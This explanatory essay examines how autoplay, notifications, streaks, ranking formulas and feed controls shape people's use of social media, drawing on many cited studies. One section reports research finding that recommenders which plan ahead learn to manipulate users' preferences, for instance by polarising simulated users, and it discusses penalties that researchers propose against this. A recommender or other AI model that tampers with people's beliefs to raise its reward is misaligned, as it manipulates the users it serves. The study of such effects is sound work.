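With autoplay off, a viewer has to act to keep watching. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) describes a trial with 76 moderate or heavy Netflix users. Half turned autoplay off and half left it on. The researchers compared each group's viewing with its records from the previous six months.

Turning off autoplay on Netflix cut viewing by an average of 21 minutes a day and made sessions 17 minutes shorter. It added about 24 seconds to the gap between episodes but had no effect on the time between sessions, so people seem to have come back about as often as before.

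UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay* attributes the result to viewers having more time to reflect on what they were watching. That may be right, but some people may just have been too comfortable to reach for the remote, which would save the same time without any reflection. According to Dong and colleagues, the participants who wanted autoplay back missed its convenience, while others valued the extra moment to think.

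The result may not carry over to short videos. Twenty-four seconds is a brief pause between episodes of a drama, but it is longer than many of the clips in Ruth's feed. In such feeds, autoplay usually starts a video as soon as it scrolls into view, so the alternative is to show a still image until she taps to play the video. This would also keep views she never chose out of the recommender's data.

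### Notifications and streaks

A recapture notification often contains no news from anyone the user knows. Instagram sent Chen and colleagues one inviting them to look at "some of today's most watched reels". Such alerts are often on by default and can be tedious to turn off. On LinkedIn, the researchers had to opt out of each type separately.

Designers can also batch alerts so that they arrive together at a set time. YouTube, for example, lets users bundle a day's notifications into one. Batching everything would be a mistake for Ruth, since a message from her sister may be urgent. A better version would deliver messages from people immediately and hold alerts about popular videos for later.

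Turning off every alert could lead some people to use their phones more. Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2021), in *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, mention users who say notifications reduce their checking, because they know they will hear when something they want is ready. Without alerts, they might go back to checking every ten minutes.

Streaks bring people back to an app even when it has nothing new for them. Snapchat counts how many days in a row two people have sent each other pictures, and one missed day ends the streak. A teenager who is tired of the app still has a reason to open it, because stopping would also end a friend's streak. Similarly, in the social game FarmVille, crops lost their value if players didn't return in time to harvest them.

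The 2023 review mentions a milder version in some Pokémon games, where certain creatures appear only at particular hours but players can finish the game without them. Streaks could be similarly mild if they survived a few missed days. People who like a daily habit would keep it, and they would lose little by taking an evening off.

### Clocks, limits and pauses

The pattern the review calls time fog comes from a study of streaming services, which noted that Netflix didn't show viewers how much time had passed since a video began. Some mobile games also fill the screen and cover the phone's clock. The obvious remedy is to show the time, and the publishing site Medium goes further by giving readers an estimate of how long an article will take before they start it. This information is easy to provide, but the dashboard in the Chirp test suggests that showing people their totals may not be enough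 to make them feel in control.

A time limit requires more from people than reading a number, and limits did reduce use in the 2020 experiment by Allcott and colleagues. But a limit on a whole app cuts Ruth off from her sister as well as from the gluten videos. Lukoff and colleagues suggest that Facebook could instead reduce the feed to posts from close friends when the time is up.

Other tools act before the feed appears. In *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of regretted social media sessions, one participant described opening an app to look up something important and landing on short videos. "I'm not here for this," the participant said, but watched them anyway. Another wanted to remove Instagram's short videos entirely. An app could help both by opening on a search box or their messages.

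The app one sec adds a pause instead. When someone opens an app they have chosen to restrict, one sec makes them wait a few seconds and then asks whether they still want to open it. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 users for six weeks. When the pause appeared, people closed the app 36 per cent of the time. They also tried to open these apps 37 per cent less often by the sixth week than in the first. In a further online experiment with 500 people, the option to cancel had a larger effect than the delay, and a message encouraging people to reflect didn't seem to help.

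This is one of the more encouraging results for friction, a small, deliberate obstacle that gives a person time to decide. But Riedel developed the app, and people who install it already want to cut down. The figures don't show how the same pause would affect someone like Martin, who might just find it annoying.

A pause could also come in the middle of a session. *Towards a Humanized Social-Media Ecosystem* (2025) proposes software that looks for signs such as fast swiping, repeated topics and late hours, and takes the user's stated goals into account. In its hypothetical example, Aisha has watched travel videos for nine minutes when a card suggests that she save her favourites and take a short break. She taps "Save & close", but a real user might swipe the card away.

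Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested an AI assistant that learns what a user intends to do and checks whether the activity on the screen fits. It asks for clarification at first and learns from the user's corrections. Over three weeks, 22 people used the assistant, a simpler system that reminded them of their intentions, and a version that only recorded their activity. The researchers concluded that the assistant helped people stay focused and keep to their intentions. Unlike a timer, it can distinguish a cookery video Ruth needs for dinner from one she has drifted into. But it has to interpret what is on her screen, and many people would be uneasy about allowing this just to waste less time.

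### Feeling in control of an app

Lukoff and colleagues think screen time is often the wrong thing to measure. They focus on people's sense of agency, the experience of initiating one's own actions. They asked 120 Americans who had each spent at least three hours on YouTube in the previous week to name three things about the mobile app that made them feel most in control of their time, and three that made them feel least in control.

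Autoplay and recommendations mostly weakened people's sense of agency, while search and playlists supported it. A playlist can help people plan when to stop, for example by choosing three songs in advance. But in 23 per cent of cases, people said recommendations made them feel more in control, because they could lean back and let YouTube choose.

The researchers then asked 13 users to sketch changes to the app and comment on mock-ups. The users wanted more control when they had come for something specific, such as a recipe, and less when they wanted to relax. The same person may therefore need two interfaces, for example one without recommendations for looking things up and one with them for relaxing.

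Lukoff later built SwitchTube, an app that lets people choose between a Focus Mode, which starts with search, and an Explore Mode, which starts with recommendations. In a trial with 46 people, Focus Mode improved their sense of agency without reducing the time they spent. On the two-selves model of users, this could be a gain, because an hour of videos that someone chose may be worth more to them than an hour they drifted into.

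However, feeling in control is weak evidence by itself that people have control. Dong and colleagues cite an experiment in which feed controls made people feel more in control even when they worked at random. SwitchTube has better support, because its users also reported that their viewing fitted their goals more closely. Designers who care about agency need to check whether people did what they came to do, as well as how they felt about it.

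Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested another way to give people control, by suppressing attention-capture patterns on existing social media sites. The university's *purpose mode helps social media users stay focused* describes how the team, led by the doctoral student Hank Lee, listed patterns from earlier catalogues and ran a field study of how distracted those patterns made people feel. Their tool, Purpose Mode, lets people keep using a site without all of its features. The university says it helps them stay focused, which is a different result from spending less time.

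### Eight heuristics for designers

In 2025, Monge Roffarello, Lukoff and Luigi De Russis turned advice from 55 papers into eight heuristics, or rules of thumb, for designing interfaces that respect people's attention. According to Politecnico di Torino's *The Digital Attention Heuristics*, they grouped these by the needs identified in self-determination theory: autonomy (acting by one's own choice), competence (being able to do things well) and relatedness (connection with others).

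| Need | Heuristic | What it asks of a design |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Promote the user's sense of agency | Provide tools for self-regulation, and friction that interrupts automatic use |
| Autonomy | Informed usage sessions | Give people what they need to decide whether to start or continue |
| Autonomy | Balance goal-directed and ritualistic uses | Serve people who have a task and people who are passing the time |
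| Autonomy | Customization | Let people understand the interface and change it to suit them |
| Competence | Align usage with user and context needs | Make it suitably easy or hard to start, act and stop |
| Competence | Inform about digital wellbeing | Help people learn good habits |
| Relatedness | Meaningful connections | Support fair contact that respects people's preferences and vulnerabilities |
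| Relatedness | Support real-world connections | Help people do things together away from the screen |

The heuristics come with 18 practical strategies. If Ruth's app followed them, a notification from her sister might open only the conversation, the feed might come in pages, and Ruth might be able to make a quick plan before she starts browsing. Designers can also use an online tool to rate an interface on each heuristic, from "well supported" to "critical violation".

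The advice is sensible, but it summarises what researchers recommend and doesn't show that an app built this way would leave people better off. The support is also uneven, with 26 of the 55 papers informing the heuristic about agency and fewer informing those about relationships. Two designers could easily disagree about how hard it should be to start a session. A company could also add a dashboard and some tips about healthy habits, then say it had followed the heuristics without changing its endless feed.

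### Self-control tools or better defaults

For years, most researchers and companies treated overuse as something for users to manage with timers, blockers and reminders. The Politecnico di Torino researchers argue that these tools often fail in the long run. Many people stop using them, and the tools can't change the designs that cause overuse because they are separate from the apps. Lukoff and colleagues describe an arms race in which the toolmakers are always on the defensive.

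Platforms can also undo a user's decision. In 2024, Chen and colleagues found that YouTube let people hide its section of short videos but brought it back after 30 days. They also cite research on teenagers who delete apps, bury them in folders or give their passwords to friends, yet still struggle to change their habits.

Warning people about dark patterns, which are interface tricks that steer people against their own interests, may not help much. Mildner, Fidel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD Recognise…*, built a mock social network containing these patterns. The 135 participants seldom recognised them, whether or not they had ADHD. Those with ADHD avoided some of the patterns more often, so people can apparently avoid a trick without recognising it.

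Settings have similar problems. Dong and colleagues watched 11 teenagers try to use the privacy and safety controls on social media, including those for screen time and notifications. The teenagers often left dense or unclear settings unchanged, and some saw extra steps as a sign that the platform was being responsible. Dong and colleagues conclude that platforms should have to show that a protection took effect and that it lasts without further work from the user. The study was small, but it gives a reason not to count every added step as helpful friction.

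There is still a good case for self-control tools that people choose themselves. Users disagree about what counts as a distraction, and analysis of their reviews suggests they want controls that are strong enough to interrupt them but flexible enough to fit their own definition. A platform can't tell that one user wants to stop by eleven on weeknights but doesn't mind staying later on Fridays. These tools are also available now, whereas a company that earns more when people stay longer has little reason to change its defaults unless the law requires it.

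The two approaches can be combined. If autoplay were off by default, Martin could turn it on with one tap and keep it on. Today it is on by default, so Ruth has to find the switch or make the effort to stop every night. It therefore makes sense to choose the default that protects Ruth, provided that the switch is easy to find and the service saves each person's choice.

This argument is weaker for features that nobody can simply turn off, since an app has to open on something and put posts in some order. It is also weaker for streaks, because a person who turns one off may disappoint a friend who still cares about it. *What is Digital Wellbeing?* (Monge Roffarello, Molino and De Russis, 2026) distinguishes collective remedies, which change what people do together, from remedies aimed at individuals and at whole systems. Two friends could agree to let their streak lapse, or a family could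 keep phones out of the bedrooms, without waiting for a company to act or relying on one person's willpower.

### Whether the gains last, and where the time goes

Most of these trials were short. The trial by Choi and colleagues lasted three weeks, and the one sec study lasted six. The 2020 experiment with time limits ran for 12 weeks, which is still too short to show whether people would keep their limits for a year. An obstacle can stop working once people tap through it out of habit, as in the example of Ruth's page breaks. The repeated pause in one sec seems to have kept working for at least six weeks, since people were opening their apps less often at the end than at the beginning.

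Platforms may also respond to a required design change by finding other ways to hold users' attention. If a company had to turn autoplay off and users' sessions became shorter, it could send more notifications or make its videos harder to stop watching. A trial in which a few dozen people change their own settings can't detect this, because the company has no reason to react to so few users.

Finding out what people do with the time they save is harder still. The Netflix researchers analysed people's Netflix records, which don't show whether they went to bed or opened YouTube. When other researchers paid people to leave Facebook, about three quarters of the time saved went to other apps. If the Netflix viewers did the same, they would spend about 5 of their 21 saved minutes a day away from screens.

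Moving to another app isn't always a failure. Someone who stops after one episode and video-calls a friend may be doing exactly what they wanted. This is one reason Monge Roffarello and colleagues object to treating screen time as a measure of well-being. They found that only 8 of 62 conference papers on "digital wellbeing" defined the term, so trials that all aim to improve it may be measuring different things. For Ruth, the relevant measure is when she gets to bed. If she turns off autoplay in one app and spends the same forty minutes in another, she still gets to bed late, even though the first company records a large fall in use.

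## Changing what recommenders are trained to achieve

Even with autoplay off and the feed split into pages, the ranking formula would place the gluten video above the kitchen photographs, so researchers have proposed changing the formula. A platform could count what people say they want as well as what they do, favour posts that appeal to people who usually disagree, or limit how much its recommender changes its users.

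### Asking people what a post was worth

The simplest change adds one term to the score:

new score = engagement score + w × s

Here s is the predicted chance that a viewer would call the post worth their time, and w is the weight on that answer. In the earlier invented example, the photographs scored 0.64 and the video 1.28. If s is 0.7 for the photographs and 0.3 for the video, any weight above 1.6 puts the photographs first.

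Platforms estimate s by surveying a small random sample of viewers and training a model to predict everyone else's answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that five of the seven platforms at an industry workshop already used such surveys. Random sampling gives surveys an advantage over likes, which often come mostly from a small group of very active users.

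The predictions are weak, however. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If half of all answers are favourable, most of such a weak model's predictions should fall between 0.4 and 0.6. Ruth's 0.7 and 0.3 might then become 0.54 and 0.46, and the platform would need a weight above 8 to put the photographs first. With a weight that high, the model's mistakes would also move posts a long way up or down.

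Newer models may do better. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey of viewers in Facebook's short-video feed about how well a video matches their interests. A model trained on the answers was right 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.5 per cent for Meta's earlier rule of thumb. In a trial with more than 10 million users, adding the model's predictions to the ranking raised the number of high ratings by 5.4 per cent and total engagement by 5.2 per cent.

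But Ruth can regret watching a video that matches her interests perfectly. The people who answer surveys also differ from those who don't. Meta gives extra weight to answers from groups that seldom respond, but this corrects only for differences the company has measured. If its data doesn't distinguish people who are too tired to answer at midnight from everyone else, the weighting won't account for their regrets.

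### Asking whether people will come back

In *Retentive Relevance*, another group at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) asked viewers how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They compared this question with one about interests and one about whether the video was worth the viewer's time. Each question received about 59,000 to 76,000 answers across 18 countries.

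Without any survey answers, the researchers' model correctly predicted whether someone would return the next day in 78 per cent of cases. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83 per cent, while the other two answers made no significant difference.

The researchers then trained a model to predict the answer about returning for every viewer and video. If p is the predicted chance that a viewer would say they were likely to return, the last stage of ranking adjusts each video's score as follows:

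- If p is above 0.76, add a fixed bonus.
- If p is below 0.38, subtract a penalty proportional to 0.38 − p.
- Otherwise, leave the score alone.

In a 14-day trial, this raised sessions per user by 0.03 per cent and cut taps on "not interested" by 2.6 per cent. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that such a short trial can't establish whether users benefit in the long run.

Their comparison gives reason to doubt that surveys will bring users' considered preferences into the feed. Of the three questions, "Was this video worth your time?" comes closest to measuring those preferences, but the answers didn't help predict who would return. A company that chooses survey questions for their effect on return visits would therefore drop it. Yet people return for many reasons besides considered preference, including habit and the fear of missing out that keeps students on Instagram.

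Return visits are still a better target than clicks, if the company measures them over a long enough period. Cunningham and colleagues describe how YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was 0.5 per cent lower after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse and removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. In both cases, the version that did worse in the end would probably have looked better in a two-week trial.

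### Favouring posts that opponents both like

Bridging-based ranking favours items that people approve of even though they usually disagree with one another. Lazar and colleagues give the example of Community Notes, the system on X through which users add corrections or context to posts. Its published method fits a formula to users' ratings of the notes:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's general appeal + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

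The software estimates raters' viewpoints and notes' slants from the pattern of ratings, so nobody has to label a person or a note as left-wing or right-wing. It then selects notes largely by their general appeal, which is the approval they receive beyond what shared viewpoints explain.

The same idea can rank posts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 per cent of raters belong to group A, with a viewpoint of −1, and the rest belong to group B, with a viewpoint of +1.

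| Post | Approval in group A | Approval in group B | Overall approval | General appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack on group B's party | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| A plan to reopen a local library | 70% | 60% | 68% | 65% |

A simple vote would put the attack first, while bridging puts the library first. Some evidence suggests that bridging improves quality. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 internal Facebook study that found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be much better than those that appealed to one side.

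But bridging can also bury a justified complaint. Suppose the first post is an accurate report that the police are mistreating people in group A's neighbourhood, and the ratings are the same. Its general appeal is still 50 per cent, because the formula counts a rejection the same way whether the post is unfair or the reader would rather not know. Very small groups may do even worse, because the software is designed to find the divisions that explain the most ratings, and a group of one user in fifty may hardly affect those divisions.

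Ranking by engagement doesn't reliably protect minorities either. A platform could use bridging as one of several ranking criteria, or only for corrections. Both options seem wiser than ranking political news by bridging alone, because a true report may divide people for years.

Increasing agreement between users doesn't necessarily make their beliefs more accurate. *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, from the University of Copenhagen, describes an experiment in which a bridging algorithm increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. A separate "intelligence" algorithm made people's factual judgments more accurate than random or engagement-based ranking did. The second result is more promising for someone trying to correct a false belief.

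### Reranking real feeds

Researchers can test other rankings without a platform's permission by using a browser extension that rearranges posts before they appear on the screen. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in 2025, reports an experiment that used such an extension with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 American election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and up for others.

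After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt cooler by a similar amount.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer experiment that used the same approach. It ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and included 9,386 American adults. A control group of 2,729 kept their usual Facebook, Reddit and X feeds, while the others each received one of five new rankings. The researchers had chosen three of the five through an open competition.

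| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Bridging minus toxicity | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
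| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to like | Not significant |
| Added news | Inserted reports from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |

Taken together, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in people's warmth towards their own party and the other by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues estimate that this would undo about two and a half years of the average rise in American polarisation. They found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or news knowledge, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

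These effects are small, and the researchers tested ten main outcomes. If nothing had really changed and the tests were independent, there would be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result, but only about a 1 per cent chance of three, the number they found. The polarisation result also agrees with the one from X.

The sample leaned Democratic and included only people who had kept the extension for at least a week. The extension did not change the feeds on their phones, which probably made the effects smaller than those a platform could achieve.

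The results are less encouraging for bridging in the strict sense, because the ranking closest to it, diverse approval, had no significant effect on polarisation. Subtracting toxicity worked better, but that ranking scored posts by their tone rather than by who approved of them, so it could push down an angry report of police abuse even if both parties thought the report was fair.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly those who received added news or challenges to stereotypes. In a Bluesky experiment with 2,000 Republicans and Democrats, however, toning down politically divisive posts made social media more enjoyable, according to Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media*.

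Reducing hostility would hardly change Ruth's feed, because her gluten videos are mostly friendly. Neither browser-extension experiment tested whether people became more willing to give up a belief when they saw good evidence against it.

### How planning ahead can pay off by changing users

A recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate because its model of users improves or because the users become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, explain that the usual measures of success reward both, although designers generally intend only the first. A site might make its users easier to predict by driving away the less predictable ones or narrowing the interests of those who stay.

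Whether a system learns to do this depends partly on how far ahead its training makes it plan. A system that plans ahead maximises:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Each r is the reward from one recommendation, such as a click, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts.

Suppose a recommender will show Ruth 30 videos, and she clicks on half of the cookery videos she sees. Showing only those brings 15 clicks on average. If it instead begins with 10 alarming videos about food additives, she clicks on only 20 per cent of them, but they worry her so much that she then clicks on 75 per cent of the next 20 videos, which are about dangerous ingredients. That brings an average of 2 + 15 = 17 clicks. A short-sighted system would never start with the alarming videos, but a system with γ close to 1 would, even though nobody programmed it to frighten her.

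Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering. To test for it, they imagine training the same system in a world where recommendations couldn't affect users' later preferences. If the system would recommend something different there, the real one is exploiting its influence over users.

They trained a recommender on five simulated users, each of whom received 30 political posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. They assumed that seeing posts from the other side would make partisan users keener on their own side. With left-wing users, the recommender used roughly the first quarter of the posts to learn what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half showed them the left-wing posts they had become keener on. It did the reverse with right-wing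 users. It couldn't polarise the centrist, so it recommended what that user already liked.

An auditor who counted the posts might have judged this feed balanced. Tampering also earned very little more reward than a simple rule that tried sources at random and then stuck with the most successful one. Even so, the system learned to tamper each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

Keeping recommenders short-sighted is an obvious remedy, but it is harder than it sounds. Krueger and colleagues trained several short-sighted systems side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. Systems that happened to make their users more predictable performed better, so they were copied. In a simulated news site, this copying made users' interests drift sooner and further. A company that tests many versions of a feed and keeps the one with the most engagement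 after a month might get a similar result.

Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the systems among separate groups of users, so that no system would benefit from its own earlier influence on them. This worked in their two simplest tests but not in the news simulation.

Both papers simulated users who could be influenced, so they show that such strategies can emerge, but not that any platform's recommender uses them. The results also complicate the earlier proposal to aim for return visits, since a system trained to bring people back next month has to account for how today's posts will change them. Asking people if they are satisfied doesn't fully solve this, because a system can also raise its ratings by making people easier to please.

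### Penalising changes that nobody has judged safe

Perhaps designers could let a recommender plan ahead but penalise it for changing people too much. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to do this before a new system reaches the public:

1. Train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can infer their preferences and predict how these will change.
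2. Simulate how the same users' preferences would develop under the new recommender.
3. Compare the result with changes that the designers have judged safe.
4. Retrain the recommender with an objective that penalises departures from those changes.

The researchers suggest two standards of safety. One is the user's preferences at the start. The other is how those preferences would have developed if the user had received random recommendations, which the researchers use as a stand-in for natural change. The new objective judges each chosen item by three sets of preferences:

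value = value to the user now + ν₁ × value by starting preferences + ν₂ × value by natural preferences

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty. Suppose both are 1, and months of recommendations have made Ruth anxious about food. A video about dangerous ingredients might be worth 0.9 to her now, but only 0.2 by her starting preferences and 0.3 by her natural ones, for a total of 1.4. A cooking video worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 would total 1.7, so the recommender would choose it.

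Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, with equal weights on the three parts.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by starting preferences | Value by natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

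Without the penalty, the system that planned ahead moved users towards preferences that were easy to serve, and what they then chose had no value by their original preferences. The penalty prevented most of this. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but engagement was about 30 per cent lower than with the unpenalised planner, though only about 8 per cent lower than with the short-sighted system. These figures come from training directly on the simulated users. When the researchers instead trained the planner on a learned model of those users, which is closer to what a company could do, the penalty reduced engagement by about 14 per cent.

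The researchers had designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. Real people's preferences are also much harder to infer than those of simulated users, and the method has to assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices.

A deeper problem is deciding which changes are safe. If Ruth's starting preferences are the standard, a recommender would be penalized for helping her stop believing her gluten theory. A penalty meant to protect her from manipulation could therefore help keep her from revising her belief. Random recommendations aren't neutral either, because they reflect what people upload. If most headache videos on the platform present wheat as the cause, most of those in a random feed will too.

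Carroll and colleagues know that their standards are crude and will flag some harmless changes. They treat a large departure as a reason to investigate, and the method seems valuable when used this way. Letting it decide automatically which changes of mind a feed may encourage would be risky, because people can want to change, and a system can't tell from clicks alone whether Ruth would welcome losing a belief.

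### When a penalty for harm has no effect

A platform could avoid judging every change and penalise only those that lead to harm. Chee and colleagues show that this can fail if the platform treats people's tastes as fixed. In their model, the platform never recommends harmful items, but users who ignore its recommendations may find harmful items elsewhere. The platform maximises:

chance of a click − λ × chance of harm

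where λ sets how much harm counts, and:

chance of harm = (1 − chance of a click) × harmful share of what the user would choose elsewhere

If tastes are fixed, the harmful share is too, so the platform can reduce harm only by getting more clicks. The recommendations that maximise clicks therefore also minimise harm, and the penalty does not change what the platform recommends, however large λ is.

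But suppose Ruth would click on weight-loss videos 80 per cent of the time and on recipes 78 per cent, and would otherwise go to another website. Suppose too that what she watches affects how drawn she is to websites that promote starvation diets. After months of weight-loss videos, those sites might make up 35 per cent of what she would choose elsewhere, compared with 15 per cent after months of recipes. Her chance of harm is then 0.20 × 0.35 = 7 per cent with the weight-loss videos and 0.22 × 0.15 = 3.3 per cent with the recipes. The platform can discover this only if it works out where her tastes will settle under each feed before it chooses one.

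Chee and colleagues tested a method that does this on film ratings, with simulated changes in taste. They counted a film as harmful if it had the most severe parental rating in a category such as violence or swearing. For action films, the chance of harm was 5.5 per cent with the method and 7.1 per cent with a system that treated tastes as fixed. The method also raised clicks slightly. These results are encouraging, but a severe rating for swearing is a poor measure of harm to an adult, and a real platform would have to justify its own list of what counts as harmful.

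### What platforms stand to lose

In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the new rankings cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. X's existing ranking apparently wasn't the best one even for keeping people on X. Companies often object that a better feed would cost them money. Active time isn't the same as revenue, but losses this small would hardly justify refusing to try one.

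Meta's survey trials also raised engagement, though companies have good reason to keep and publicise changes that do. Such results show that some improvements for users also benefit the company, but they are little evidence about improvements that would lead people to leave sooner. A feed that helped people as much as the time limits in the 2020 experiment did would presumably lose much of the time that those limits cut.

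When Ruth opened the app to answer her sister, the best ranking might have shown her the message, the kitchen photographs and nothing else worth staying for. She would have gone to bed more than half an hour earlier. A company that sells advertisements would count this as a loss unless it made her more likely to return, which it might not.

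## Letting people correct their feeds and reconsider their beliefs

A company that won't change its ranking for everyone can still let Ruth change her own feed. If the platform keeps treating her as someone who is sure about gluten, she can use a control to correct that. She still needs good evidence and good questions to decide whether gluten causes her headaches, and some researchers hope that an AI could supply both.

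### Telling a feed to stop

Each recommendation on YouTube's homepage has a menu with a "Not interested" button. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) tested the button in August 2022 with 139 automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as criticism of religion or right-wing politics, and then made 40 attempts to get rid of the topic, all by the same method.

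| What the account did | Average change in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|
| Pressed "Not interested" | −88% |
| Deleted videos from its watch history | −77% |
| Pressed "Don't recommend channel" | −49% |
| Disliked videos it had watched | −45% |
| Watched neutral news instead | −38% |
| Opened recommended videos and disliked them | −30% |
| Only refreshed the page | +32% |

Each figure comes from about 20 accounts, so the smaller gaps between methods mean little. "Don't recommend channel" removed nearly all the rejected channels, but other channels on the same topic replaced them. If Ruth used it on the man who warned her about doctors, she might see someone else giving the same warning.

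No method significantly changed the recommendations beside a video. The researchers always collected these beside the same video on the unwanted topic, so YouTube may have been matching its recommendations to that video. Ruth would probably still see gluten videos recommended beside a gluten video, whatever she had pressed on the homepage.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, studied TikTok by copying one account's viewing history onto several new accounts, so they could attribute later differences between the feeds to what each copy did next. In a test with cooking videos, the topic made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for copies that kept watching it, 16 per cent for copies that skipped it and 4.75 per cent for copies that pressed "Not interested", which was about what an account with no history would see. In 15 further runs, which also covered fitness and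 sports betting, pressing the button worked better than skipping in ten and about as well in five.

The researchers then had some of the accounts start watching the topic again. It returned to the feeds of 11 of the 15 accounts that had only skipped it, and 5 of the 15 that had used the button. This may not be a fault, because people do regain interests. These accounts also watched every video on the topic among the 200 they were shown, which is far more than a single lapse. But TikTok can't distinguish a renewed interest from a habit that someone is trying to break. It would respect Ruth's decision better if her "Not interested" lasted until she withdrew it.

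In the earlier example of a runaway feed, videos about gluten grew to 86 per cent of Ruth's feed. A cut as large as the one on YouTube would bring them back down to about 10 per cent, where they started. If she kept reacting slightly more to gluten videos than to others, they would return to 86 per cent ten days later.

People may also get weaker results than bots do. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), an interview study, one participant who finished a single long video then had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to undo the effect. Kaplan and colleagues accept that a statistically significant drop can still disappoint users. Their result also may not hold for long, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that such audits are hard to reproduce and go out of date quickly.

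### Why so few people use the controls

Most of the platforms at the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues said that only a few per cent of their users actively used ranking controls, apart from choosing whom to follow. This is partly because people don't know about the controls. In a survey by Liu, Wu and Resnick, 44 per cent of American YouTube users had never noticed the "Not interested" button. TikTok puts its version in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video, and neither place is obvious.

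Among people who knew YouTube's button and had received videos they didn't want, 83 per cent had used it in response. This is consistent with the platforms' figures, because people who have pressed a button once may not use it regularly. But it suggests that making controls easier to find would help.

Others try to train the feed through their behaviour. Participants in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* lingered on posts they wanted more of, and some talked about a subject aloud, hoping the platform was listening. Twelve said they had stopped using a platform, or moved to another, when its recommendations became repetitive or no longer suited them. *PILOT* (2025), a study of ways to steer social media feeds, points out that some people don't realise an algorithm is choosing their posts. Those people have no reason to look for a way to correct their feeds.

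People rarely opt out of a topic deliberately, but when they do, the choice may reveal more about what they value than a long record of clicks. Regulators want platforms to give such signals more weight.

### Resetting the history or editing the profile

A reset discards what the recommender has learned and starts again with a general feed. TikTok lets people do this by refreshing their "For You" page. For Ruth, a reset would clear out gluten along with everything the recommender had got right, but it wouldn't change her habits. New accounts in the TikTok audit saw fitness videos only 1.5 per cent of the time. If gluten restarted at that level and Ruth reacted as in the runaway example, it would fill more than half her feed again by the eleventh day.

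An editable profile lets a user correct one mistake and keep the rest of the profile. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes a list of the topics the app infers a person likes, with options to see more or less of each. Instagram introduced the list for short videos in December 2025 and had extended it to the Explore page and the main feed by June 2026. Some posts now have a label naming the interest that produced the recommendation, such as "From Running".

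Such a label could help Ruth reconsider her beliefs more than a "Not interested" button could. The words "From Gluten-free" above each new story would remind her that the app chose that story because of what she had watched.

The list covers topics, but Ruth's difficulty is with one claim. She may still want wheat-free recipes while wanting fewer people telling her that wheat causes headaches. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Facebook began letting people add or remove interests by writing to a chatbot in plain language. Ruth could ask for fewer videos blaming gluten and more from headache specialists, though the audits of YouTube and TikTok didn't test whether platforms follow requests like this.

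The company also decides what people can ask for. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, noted that users of Instagram's new control couldn't ask for more posts from accounts they follow. The omission is strange, since following an account is one of the clearest ways for people to show what they want. Meta's *User Control* does list some alternatives, such as a Facebook tab for friends' updates and custom feeds on Threads.

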